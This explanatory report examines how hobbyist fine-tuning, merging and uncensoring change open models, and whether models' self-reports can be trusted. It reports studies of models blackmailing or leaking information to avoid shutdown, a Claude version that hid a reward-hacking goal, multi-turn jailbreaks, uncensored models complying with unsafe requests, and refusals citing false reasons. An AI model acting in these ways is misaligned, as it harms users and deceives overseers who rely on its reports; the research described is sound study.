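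In short conversations, the prompt worked about as well as the adapter. But when the researchers inserted long passages from old books between the prompt and the request, the prompted model did worse than a model with no prompt, while the adapter kept working. The researchers think this is because a prompt loses influence as it gets further from the text the model is processing, whereas an adapter acts on every token. The adapters were also much better than the prompt against attackers who built up to a harmful request over several turns.

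The adapter that gave the best protection also refused harmless requests 10 to 18 percentage points more often and was worse at programming and using tools. Prompting with the constitution summary helped more than an ordinary safety prompt in tests where a model could leak embarrassing information to avoid being shut down. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and a larger model given the whole constitution might follow it better. Still, a hobbyist who relies on a prompt should test it late in a long conversation as well as at the start.

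Trained-in values can fade too, in this case because of further training. Khursheed and colleagues trained an open-weight OpenAI model to follow a short constitution, then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The constitution training sometimes slowed the shift to rule-breaking but didn't prevent it. They also cite a study in which a small share of conflicting examples erased values that a model had learned from documents. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own data may therefore erase part of its carefully trained character.

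### Stories about kind AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether training text about AI affects a model's behaviour by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

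The researchers asked each base model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second. The table shows the share of answers that chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
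|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and they helped in situations they didn't describe. The difference also persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which is some evidence against the worry that stories about dangerous AIs make future models worse.

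The models chose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world, and the researchers could afford to train each model only once. The added documents also included news articles, research papers and textbook chapters, so the results in the table don't isolate the effect of fiction.

Kutasov and colleagues tested something closer to what story-writers have in mind. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many portrayed nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. The researchers wrote characters with good mental health, who could set boundaries and stay calm, but they don't know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

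Researchers disagree about when to introduce such material. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of a model's pretraining documents. Models trained on them from the start made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but a model trained on them only near the end did not. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents at the very end worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2% when they were added at the end and 13.2% when they were added throughout. The two projects used different material and tests, so timing may not be the only reason their results differ.

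The timing matters to hobbyists because they can only work on a finished model. Minder and colleagues add that the benefits shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the persona from pretraining. So stories may not help a hobbyist much if their sample conversations portray a different character.

Posting stories online and waiting for companies to collect them is unlikely to achieve much. Kutasov and colleagues' stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, so it would take two million of them to make up 1% of a 500-billion-token training set, and many companies train on far more text than that. But when the researchers added just 12,000 such stories to their other training documents, bad behaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. A story is therefore much more likely to have an effect if somebody deliberately selects it for training, as the users of Hyperstition's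 collection did.

### Merging in a well-liked model

People usually like a model for its manner, such as its warmth or frankness. A merge mixes in everything that distinguishes that model from its base, including opinions and habits its fans have never noticed. Whether the trait they like survives the merge depends on how the models' weights differ.

Suppose a model has two weights and the base is (1, 1). Training for warmth moves one copy to (1.4, 1), and training for frankness moves another to (1, 1.4). Merging the copies by averaging gives (1.2, 1.2), which keeps half of each change. Task arithmetic can add both changes in full, giving (1.4, 1.4). But if the frankness training had instead lowered the first weight, giving (0.6, 1), the average would be (1, 1), which is the base model with neither trait.

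Applying half of a change in the weights may also produce much more or less than half of a trait, because a model's output isn't proportional to its weights. For example, a model that multiplies its two weights together outputs 1 with weights of either (2, 0.5) or (0.5, 2), but about 1.56 with their average, (1.25, 1.25). Merging two models that behave identically can therefore produce one that behaves differently.

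Crisostomi explains the successes and failures of task arithmetic by relating task vectors to gradients. After one training step on a set of warm answers, with gradient g_W and learning rate η, the task vector is −ηg_W. For frank answers it is −ηg_F. Adding them gives

−η(g_W + g_F)

which is the same as a single step on both sets together. For short training runs, merging is therefore roughly a substitute for training on the combined examples. The comparison gets less accurate as training goes on, and being good at a task doesn't guarantee that a model will merge well.

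Traits can therefore interfere in a merge for the same reason that training on recipes can weaken refusals. Adding a small frankness vector, v, makes warm answers less likely if g_W · v is positive. Warmth and good German probably combine easily, because a warm answer can be in any language. Warmth and frankness are more likely to conflict, because they require different answers to the same request.

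Experiments with adapters show that this kind of arithmetic can work for character. Maiya and colleagues trained one adapter on the larger model's answers and another on the small model's self-descriptions, then released a merge of the two. Lowet and Kurzeja instead trained a second adapter on similar documents based on a handbook about careful work, with no moral content, and subtracted its effect from the constitution adapter. The result raised the success rate against gradual attacks by about 30 percentage points over the unprotected model, compared with 15 for the constitution adapter alone. Neither experiment blended two different characters, which is what many hobbyists want to do.

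Anyone who copies the subtraction has to apply it to the product BA, because subtracting the thin matrices B and A separately gives a different result. For example, suppose B and A are single numbers, 2 and 3 in one adapter and 4 and 1 in the other. The correct difference is 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 2, but subtracting them separately gives (2 − 4) × (3 − 1) = −4.

One way to test a merged model is to show it and both of its parent models a bad first novel and ask each whether the book is ready to send to publishers. This is a better test than a friendly chat, where warmth and frankness rarely conflict.

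## The belief that a model can explain its own training

The quickest way to check a merge or a fine-tune is to ask the new model about itself. Someone who has merged a warm model with a frank one might ask whether it would be honest about a bad novel, and take a confident "yes" as a sign that the merge worked. People also ask models why they refused, what their makers trained them on, and what they "really" value. The user who complained that gpt-oss wouldn't write a long story seems to have accepted the model's mention of company policies as the real reason. The number of hobbyists who rely on such answers is unknown.

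A model's answer to a question about its training could carry information about that training, because training shaped the weights that produce the answer. Some self-descriptions are also right for simple reasons. A model can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is in its context, and it can name its maker if it learned the name in post-training.

Trusting a model's explanations can mean believing that it remembers its training, that it can observe its own processing, or that the values it states predict what it will do. The evidence is different for each claim.

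### Whether a model remembers its training

Training changes a model's weights a little at a time, and the weights keep no record of which example caused which change. When asked what it was trained on, a model produces a likely answer, which may come from text about other models. A model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers may therefore claim to be ChatGPT. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that even a model that accurately calls itself "a transformer-based language model" might do so because its makers trained it to, without examining its own architecture.

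Still, fine-tuning can change a model's description of itself even when the examples contain no such descriptions. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), and Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of their tests on open-weight models:

- They trained one model to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. They then asked which it preferred, risk or safety.
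- They trained another to write code with security flaws, and asked whether its code was secure.
- They trained a third to steer a conversation until the other person said a particular word, without using the word itself. They then asked which word it wanted the user to say.

With a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, the smallest possible kind, the models described their trained habit in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code. For the word game, they did so in 66% of answers with one word and 56% with the other.

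This is good evidence that a model's self-description can reflect its fine-tuning, but the model doesn't need to remember the training to give one. Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same answers by adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal numbers. Training on gambles may push a model towards risk on any question, including questions about itself. The effect was also narrow, since the list for risky choices made a model describe its code as insecure in only 18% to 22% of answers.

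These habits were strong, and the researchers asked about them directly. In one question, they told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way. A hobbyist who asks "Did my training change anything else?" gives no such hint. Models can also fail to disclose a habit when asked. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the programs that scored its answers. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found signs of it in the model's internal numbers.

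### Whether a model can observe its own processing

Anthropic also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. An answer in the nineties that ends in 5 has to be 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

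The researchers think the model learned to explain arithmetic from text by people, who do carry the 1, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum. Some of the model's explanations were correct. When it wrote out the steps for the square root of 0.64, the intermediate step it described was present in its internal numbers. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that left no trace in them.

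To test whether models can ever report on their internal state, Lindsey changed that state and asked about it. For the concept of capital letters, Lindsey recorded Claude's internal numbers on a prompt in capitals and subtracted those for a control prompt. This gave a pattern, v, which Lindsey added to the numbers at one layer, h, during a new conversation:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the strength of the injection. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that someone might have injected a thought and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, before their own output could have given them a clue. Lindsey warns that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and that the models may have invented other details in their answers.

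In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude's reply to an unrelated question. Claude described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, Claude described the word as intended. This second explanation was false, even though it depended on the model's internal state, as real introspection requires.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on models that hobbyists can download. At one injection strength, the chat version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.8% of the trials that had one and in none of the trials without one. The base model answered "yes" about 40% of the time in both kinds of trial, so its answers didn't distinguish between them. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell them apart first appeared after preference training, and training on example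 answers alone didn't produce it.

Removing refusals from Gemma raised its detection rate to 63.8%, but the model also falsely reported an injection in 7.3% of trials without one. The researchers suspect that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. A hobbyist who finds an uncensored model more forthcoming about its inner workings may therefore be seeing better detection, more false reports, or both.

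The rates for the unedited Gemma also show why a denial means so little. Suppose half the trials contain an injected thought. A "yes" is then strong evidence of one, but the chance that a thought was present after a "no" is

0.892 / (0.892 + 1) ≈ 0.47

which is barely lower than the original 50%.

Researchers dispute what the injection test measures. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites critics who found that models couldn't reliably tell a change in their internal numbers from a matching change in their input, which suggests that they detect only that something is odd. The paper's own results depended heavily on background text. A Llama model with 70 billion weights was 75.2% accurate with no such text and 37.9% accurate with a document favourable to introspection, while a Qwen model showed the opposite pattern. Detecting an injected concept also doesn't show that a model can explain why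 it refused a request.

### Reasons that models give for refusing

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tested several models by telling them to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, refused 166 times in the first run, citing length in 103 of those refusals. Over the whole study, 69.8% of its refusals cited length.

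One such refusal concerned the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China. GPT-4.1 repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases, which casts doubt on the explanation, even though this page was longer than about 97% of the collection.

The researchers later cut the refused pages to their first 19,000 characters, about the median length, and tried again. The model repeated some of them, so length may have mattered for those pages. It refused others and still gave length as the reason. Dai and colleagues treat such reasons as wording that models have learned to use when refusing, which may or may not match the cause. They studied hosted models, but anyone can try the same test at home.

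### Whether stated values predict behaviour

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, comparing the principles they endorse in general with what they do in specific situations.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, the most thorough test of this belief, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied twelve models on nine behavioural evaluations. In one, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject, and then asked the model to predict those rates. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted 0% for every subject. The table shows how well different predictions tracked the real rates, averaged over models and evaluations.

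| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
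| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information made the answers more accurate, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's answer mostly reflects a theory of how AI assistants behave. Given only a description, models also underestimated their rates of harmful behaviour by an average of 19 percentage points.

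These correlations measure whether a model can identify which situations bring out a behaviour. A model could fail at that and still describe its general character correctly. Contreras (2026) tested these general descriptions by comparing models with each other in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He gave 25 models 300 questions, 30 times each, about habits such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. Separately, 151 people rated samples of the models' answers to ordinary requests.

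The models described themselves consistently, but the average correlation between their self-descriptions and the human ratings was only 0.09 across five traits. For caution, it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded. The correlation was higher for wordiness, at 0.40, but still had large uncertainty. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, within individual models, higher self-ratings on several traits generally went with lower scores for behaviour.

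Some evidence supports this belief. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a different model trained on the same data, and that its predictions changed when its behaviour did. This may be a form of self-knowledge, but hobbyists rarely train models for it. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models' narrow predictions improved, but the training also changed their behaviour, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

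### Whether a conversation teaches the model anything

A related mistake is to believe that chatting with a model trains it. The mistake is easy to make because a model's use of its context and outside stores, two of Lin's three kinds of memory, can look like learning.

Suppose the maker of the sea captain model tells it to stop saying "matey". It may obey for the rest of the conversation because her instruction is still in the context, and it may obey next week if her software saves notes and inserts them into later chats. Neither requires any change to the model's weights, but she could understandably conclude that it has learned, especially if it says it will remember.

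Lin suggests asking where a product stores information and how it reuses it. Someone running a model at home can check in a minute whether a long conversation changed the weights, by comparing the weights file's checksum before and after. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it will almost certainly change if any part of the file does. To rule out saved notes, the user can turn them off and start a new chat.

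The belief is partly right about later models. A company may train its next model on saved conversations, and hobbyists can fine-tune a model on their own saved chats.

Simple theories of these products may also make people more trusting. For *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about chatbots and the services connected to them. Participants had a simpler picture of systems built around ChatGPT than of those built around Google's Gemini, and they trusted the ChatGPT systems more. Twenty-one people are too few to show how common this pattern is.

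### Awakened models and alignment breakthroughs

Some people go further and conclude that their conversations have woken a model up, or that they have solved alignment with its help. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reported in 2025 that the moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts, had banned over 100 users. The moderators said that these users believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one, and that flattery from chatbots was to blame. The count doesn't measure how common such beliefs are, because it depends on whom the moderators noticed and how they judged them.

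*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. It addresses people whose chatbot has chosen a name for itself (often "Nova"), described a special bond with them, or helped them find a new framework for alignment. It says it will not demean them or their AI companion. It argues that post-training rewards answers people like, and that models are very good at inferring from small clues what a particular person would like. Someone who hopes to meet a newly conscious being gives many such clues. The post quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "I was asking leading questions, and it kept giving back leading responses." The user had been exploring the idea that a chatbot was conscious and, by their own account, later needed psychiatric care.

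A commenter objected that the post seemed to dismiss AI consciousness, which remains an open question. The commenter also reported unpublished experiments in which suppressing internal patterns linked to deception made models more likely to claim subjective experience. The post's author agreed that models might be conscious, but doubted that special conversations with particular users were waking them up. The author thought a model discussing its awakening was probably no more conscious than the same model helping with geometry homework.

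The facts about memory support part of that reply. If the weights haven't changed, the conversation can't have woken the model in any way that lasts outside the context and saved notes. But these facts can't show whether the model was already conscious, or whether a prompt could put it into an unusual state for the length of a chat. The model's own claims can't settle these questions either, for the same reasons that apply to its other self-descriptions.

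For people who believe they have made a discovery, eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, recommends three steps:

1. Give a write-up to a different leading model with its memory features off, without saying whose idea it is. Decide beforehand how much weight to put on the answer.
2. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, record what it predicts, and run the experiment.
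3. If the idea survives, publish the shortest and clearest version and ask for criticism.

The post tells readers that being fooled doesn't make them stupid, and that an idea can have value even if a model helped with it. The first step still relies on a model's judgement, which may also be wrong, and eggsyntax considers the experiment more important.

In the comments, Charlie Steiner objected that scientists can do good work without a new experiment or even a hypothesis. He thought it better to ask whether people know the current state of the field and have made their idea useful to others. eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that readers who had been fooled would decide that the exception applied to them.

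An experiment can usually test an alignment method. Suppose someone writes a long prompt that seems to give a model lasting concern for human welfare, and the main evidence is that the model now describes itself as aligned. They could put the prompt in one set of new chats and an unrelated text of the same length in another, then compare how the model handles requests chosen in advance. To test whether the effect lasts, they would also need new chats without the prompt.

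### What to do instead of asking

Most questions that people put to a model about itself can be turned into a test of its behaviour.

| Question to the model | Check to run instead |
|---|---|
| "Why did you refuse?" | Change the suspected cause and nothing else, for example by shortening the text |
| "What were you trained on?" | Look for published training data. For a particular passage, enter the first half and see whether the model continues it word for word |
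| "What do you really value?" | Give it requests in which two values conflict, and read what it does |
| "Did the edit work?" | Give the original and the edited model the same requests, and compare the answers without knowing which is which |
| "Will you remember this?" | Start a new chat with saved notes off |

If a model can continue a long, distinctive passage word for word, that is good evidence that the passage was in its training data. Failure to do so is weak evidence that it wasn't, because models don't memorise most of what they are trained on.

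Each check needs repeated trials. GPT-4.1 refused 75 of the 100 times Dai and colleagues asked it to repeat the page on anti-abortion movements, and none of the 100 times they asked it to repeat their control page, on skilled workers. Someone who tried the first page only once could have concluded that the model always refuses it or that it never does.

If a model refuses a request with probability p, the typical error in the rate measured over n independent attempts is

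√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true refusal rate is 75%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 10 percentage points with 20 attempts and about 4 with 100. Someone testing whether length causes a refusal might find 15 refusals in 20 attempts with the full text and 13 in 20 with a shortened version. That difference could easily be due to chance. A drop from 15 to 2 would be strong evidence that length matters.

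Judging a model's values or manner is harder to automate. Contreras found that models' descriptions of how responsive they were had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A hobbyist who asks one model about itself and has another check the answer may therefore find that the models agree when people reading the same samples would not. Having a few people rate the samples with the models' names hidden is safer.

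A model's description of itself can still help its maker decide what to test. If a fine-tuned model describes its own code as secure or insecure, its maker should inspect the code in either case.

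## Which mistaken beliefs do the most damage

A hobbyist can have a wrong theory of fine-tuning and still make a good model, just as Wash's interviewees could take sensible precautions while picturing hackers as burglars. The damage a mistaken belief does depends on four things:

- how common it is among people who make and share models
- whether those people would build something different if they knew better
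- how bad the result is when the belief is wrong
- whether anyone would notice the fault before it hurt somebody

Let N be the number of people who hold a belief and c the share of them who would otherwise have built something different. Let h be the average harm from each of their models, and u the chance that nobody notices the fault in time. Then

damage = N × c × h × u

Because these quantities multiply, a popular belief can still do little damage. Suppose 10,000 people hold one belief and 1% of them would act differently without it, while 1,000 people hold another and 40% would act differently. If h and u are the same for both, the second belief does four times as much damage, because it changes 400 models rather than 100.

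Nobody has measured these quantities for hobbyists, so the table gives rough judgements. The most damaging belief comes first, and "thin" marks judgements with little direct evidence.

| Belief | How common | Would people build something different? | How bad | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A model learns only what its training data says | Unknown, though makers rarely publish safety tests (thin) | Yes, many would test refusals before publishing | Usually mild, serious if vulnerable people use the model (thin) | Unlikely, because the new skill works |
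| 2. Alignment is a removable layer | Some makers state it openly, but nobody has counted them (thin) | Partly, since most would remove refusals anyway | Changed judgement, sometimes worse mathematics | Unlikely, because people check only the refusals |
| 3. A model can explain its own training | Unknown (thin) | Yes, if they accept its answer instead of testing | Lets other faults through (thin) | Unlikely, because the answer sounds plausible |
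| 4. Values can be written in with prompts, examples or merges | Unknown, though character cards are popular (thin) | Yes, some would add other safeguards | Mild in a game, serious if a prompt is the only safeguard (thin) | Often, because the character visibly slips |
| 5. Safety training makes models less capable | The complaint is familiar, but nobody has counted believers (thin) | Rarely, since most want the refusals gone anyway | Small, because test scores barely change | Likely, because ordinary tests would show it |

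The evidence on how common the beliefs are is too weak to rank them by, so the ranking depends on the other three columns. Among the 662 Hugging Face threads in *When Models Meet Users*, only four concerned bias or moderation, compared with 137 about access and licensing. But the paper excluded models whose discussions were mostly political or non-technical, such as Perplexity's retrained R1, and opinions about censorship would have been easiest to find in those discussions.

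The belief about training data ranks first because the people who hold it usually don't want to weaken a model's refusals. If they knew about the side effects, many would presumably test for them. The order of the lower three is much less certain. For example, the belief about writing in values would move up if many applications turned out to rely on a system prompt as their only protection.

### The case for putting the removable layer first

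The obvious alternative ranking puts the belief that alignment is a removable layer first. Makers of uncensored models rely on this belief, many people download those models, and some criminals use them. The evidence about the reach of these models is also far better than the evidence about anything else in the table.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" and found 8,608 repositories of language models whose makers had probably tried to weaken their safeguards. These repositories had 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. They are a small part of a site with over two million models, and their combined downloads only slightly exceed the 38.4 million of one ordinary Qwen model. The search terms also included "roleplay" and "unlock", so some of the models may have kept their safeguards.

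Makers released these models faster and faster through 2024, but growth had slowed by the summer of 2025. Sokhansanj thinks growth slowed because companies were releasing fewer notable models to alter. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* used a different method, tracing uncensored models through their parent models and training data, and counted 42 new ones in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

The 8,608 repositories belong to 1,303 accounts, but the top five received 60.6% of the downloads and the top 20 received 85.8%. The busiest account hosts 1,593 repositories. Most of these accounts seem to belong to individuals or small teams.

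The models are also easy to run at home. The most common size is about eight billion weights, which fits on a good gaming graphics card, and 53.5% of the repositories contain files in GGUF, a format for ordinary computers. According to Sokhansanj, quantized copies make up 47.5% of the repositories but 10.1% of the downloads. The download share is probably too low, because he counted unlabelled models as full precision. He also reports 2.76 million downloads for GGUF files and 9.2 million for the busiest account. Those figures are hard to reconcile, since all seven of that account's models in his test were GGUF.

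For that test, he gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and to five unaltered ones. The altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Model size made no consistent difference. Compliance increased least for requests for biased content, such as racial stereotypes.

The test shows that most of these models work as labeled, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Sokhansanj based some of the requests on Chinese regulations, and one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. He also selected the models by family, size and date, so the average may not apply to all 8,608.

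Sokhansanj calls the changes "surgical", which is close to the removable-layer belief. He notes that few answers were nonsensical and cites earlier work in which altered models kept their scores on general benchmarks. But all 50 of his own requests were unsafe, so his test couldn't have detected a change like the optimism about share prices that Fafuła found.

### What is known about criminal use

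The best evidence of misuse comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which identified 11,598 uncensored models. This total is harder to interpret than Sokhansanj's because it includes models that were never modified to remove safeguards, such as Mistral's original 7B base model. Ten models account for nearly half of the downloads, and most of them are general-purpose releases of this kind.

The researchers then searched directories of AI tools for words such as "uncensored" and confirmed 52 websites that ran on at least one model from their list. Of these, 37 offered "not safe for work" role-play, with themes that can be erotic, dark or about self-harm. Eight offered "not safe for work" stories, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, with some overlap. The researchers class all three kinds of service as malicious, although erotic fiction for adults is legal in many countries.

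Some of the researchers' findings were clearly serious. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and reportedly hosted prompts about child sexual abuse. The service had begun removing them, but users disguised new ones to get past its rules. Of 16,106 listings from three underground forums, 32 were about uncensored models. Twenty of those advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for paid criminal chatbots.

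The share of all use that is criminal is unknown, but several figures suggest it is small. Of 229 open-source programs that used these models, the researchers classed 14 as malicious: 11 for "not safe for work" role-play, including one that imitated Hitler, and three for "not safe for work" stories. Makers mentioned "not safe for work" role-play in the descriptions of about 30% of the models. They mentioned offensive cybersecurity in under 4%, and security professionals also use such tools to test their own systems.

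These figures count programs and descriptions, though, not people or crimes. A fraudster with a private copy could hurt many victims without appearing in any of them. Hosted services provide little evidence either, because they seldom offer uncensored models. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that sells access to models from many companies.

### Deliberate removal and accidental damage

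The rival ranking is right that uncensored models reach many people and that some people do serious harm with them. But most of that harm doesn't depend on anyone misunderstanding how alignment works. In 85% of the malicious services that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* examined, the service's purpose matched what the model's maker had advertised, so the developers had apparently chosen a model that suited them. A criminal who learns that removing refusals can also affect a model's judgement won't give up, and may test several versions to find a better one.

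In the formula, h is high for some uncensored models, but c is low. Better explanations might change how makers edit a model and what they check afterwards, but would seldom change whether they remove the refusals. The harm from deliberate removal calls for other responses, such as enforcing the law or moderating the sites that host models.

The belief still ranks second because it also causes accidents. A novelist may download an uncensored model to write a murder scene and later ask it about her savings, not knowing that the edit that removed its refusals could also have made it more optimistic. Someone who merges models may include an uncensored one for its prose, then share the result with people who didn't ask for a model with missing refusals. Correct beliefs could prevent both mistakes, because neither person wanted the side effect.

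Accidentally weakening a model's refusals can harm people who don't know what they are using. A distressed teenager who asks a homework helper about hurting himself isn't looking for an uncensored model, and he depends on it to respond safely. A defender of the rival ranking could reply that accidental damage hardly matters, because weakened refusals do harm only if somebody makes a harmful request, and a person who wants dangerous instructions can already download a model built to give them. This is a good argument about determined criminals, but it is weaker for people like the teenager.

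The removable-layer belief would belong at the top of this ranking if a survey showed that many makers would stop publishing uncensored models once they understood the side effects. The belief about training data would drop if harmless fine-tuning at hobbyists' usual settings rarely weakened refusals, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found for some models. Anyone ranking practices instead of beliefs, as a regulator might, could reasonably put removing safeguards first.

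### How people document the models they share

How likely someone is to notice an accidental fault in a model depends partly on what its maker writes about it. In *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024) examined 159,132 models and found that only 14% had a tag naming their training data.

The researchers also read the descriptions of 389 models, chosen mainly from the most downloaded of each type. About 58% gave some information about training data, and 18% discussed possible bias. More than a third of the models with training data information lacked the tag, so the 14% figure understates how many makers disclosed something. That figure also covers all kinds of models, including programs that learned to play simple games, and dates from February 2023, before most of today's hobbyist fine-tunes existed.

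Newer work suggests the problem remains. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) tried to generate standard records, similar to ingredient lists, from information in Hugging Face repositories. The fields for limitations and responsible use were often weak or missing. Popular models may be better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher for documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded.

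In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face about this, along with 95 programmers who had used models from the site in their own software.

| Question | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Have traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent | 27.9% | 31.4% |
| Check a model's parent from tags and descriptions on the site | 60.0% | 40.0% |
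| Check it by inspecting the weights or by a manual audit | 24.0% | 14.7% |
| Name hidden bias as a main worry | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Name poor documentation as a main worry | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Name performance below what the maker claimed as a main worry | 32.0% | 42.1% |

Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of their models. Almost two-thirds said lack of time was often or always an obstacle, while few blamed secrecy or competition. When information was missing, users searched elsewhere, asked other people, tested the model themselves or chose another one.

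The two groups also disagreed about where information belongs. 65% of publishers put test results in the README file, while the largest group of users (37.7%) expected them in the model card. Part of this disagreement may come from using different names for the same file, because on Hugging Face the README file is the model card. But publishers also tended to put training settings in the README, while users were more likely to look for them in a separate configuration file.

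The survey is limited evidence about hobbyists, because more than half of the publishers were researchers and only about 7% of those invited replied. Ajibode and colleagues also didn't ask whether anyone tests refusals. Still, if professionals rarely look beyond a model's parent, people who choose a model to run at home are unlikely to look further.

### One error in four steps

When documentation is poor, an accidental fault can spread from a fine-tune to a merge, then to a quantized copy, and then to an application. The numbers in this example are invented.

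1. **Fine-tune.** A hobbyist trains a chat model on everyday German conversations. Its rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rises from 2% to 20%. She tests only its German, which is excellent, and writes that the training data was harmless.
2. **Merge.** A second hobbyist averages her model with a storytelling model that gives harmful answers to 4% of such requests. The merged model ends up about halfway between them, at 12%. He names both parents but says nothing about refusals.
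3. **Quantized copy.** A third person makes smaller copies of the merged model in five sizes and adds an automatically generated description. The rate stays near 12%.
4. **Application.** A programmer uses one of the copies in a homework helper for German teenagers. She sees a well-known company's model named as its ancestor and assumes that the company's safety training still applies.

Everyone in this example has told the truth, and nobody has tested a dangerous request.

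Measurements on real models fit the middle steps. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* measured how often a sample of merges, compressed copies and their parent models answered harmful requests without refusing. One merge did so 58.2% of the time, between its parents' 47.3% and 85.5%. Compressed copies answered 68.1% of the requests on average, compared with 71.9% for the models they came from. The researchers had classed all of these models as uncensored, so the results are only indirect evidence about a slightly weakened chat model. They do suggest that neither merging nor compression reliably repairs the fault.

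The first step is the easiest to check, because the German fine-tuner has the original model on her computer and knows exactly what she changed. She can give both versions the same 100 dangerous requests and expect about two harmful answers from the original and about 20 from hers. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the test takes a little over an hour, plus the time to read the answers.

Checking takes more work at every later step because there are more models to test. Suppose other people use her fine-tune in three merges, each merge has five quantized copies, and each copy goes into two applications. One comparison at the start would replace three after merging, 15 after quantization or 30 at the end. Later tests are also harder to interpret. If the homework helper gives a dangerous answer, the cause could be the German training, the storytelling model, the quantization or the programmer's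 prompt.

Finding the cause would mean tracing the model's ancestry back three steps, which few people in the survey had ever done. When publishers or users suspected a flaw in a parent model, they mostly tested their own model's behavior and relied less on tracing lineage. Testing can confirm that the homework helper is unsafe, but the people behind the other 29 applications won't learn of the flaw from it.

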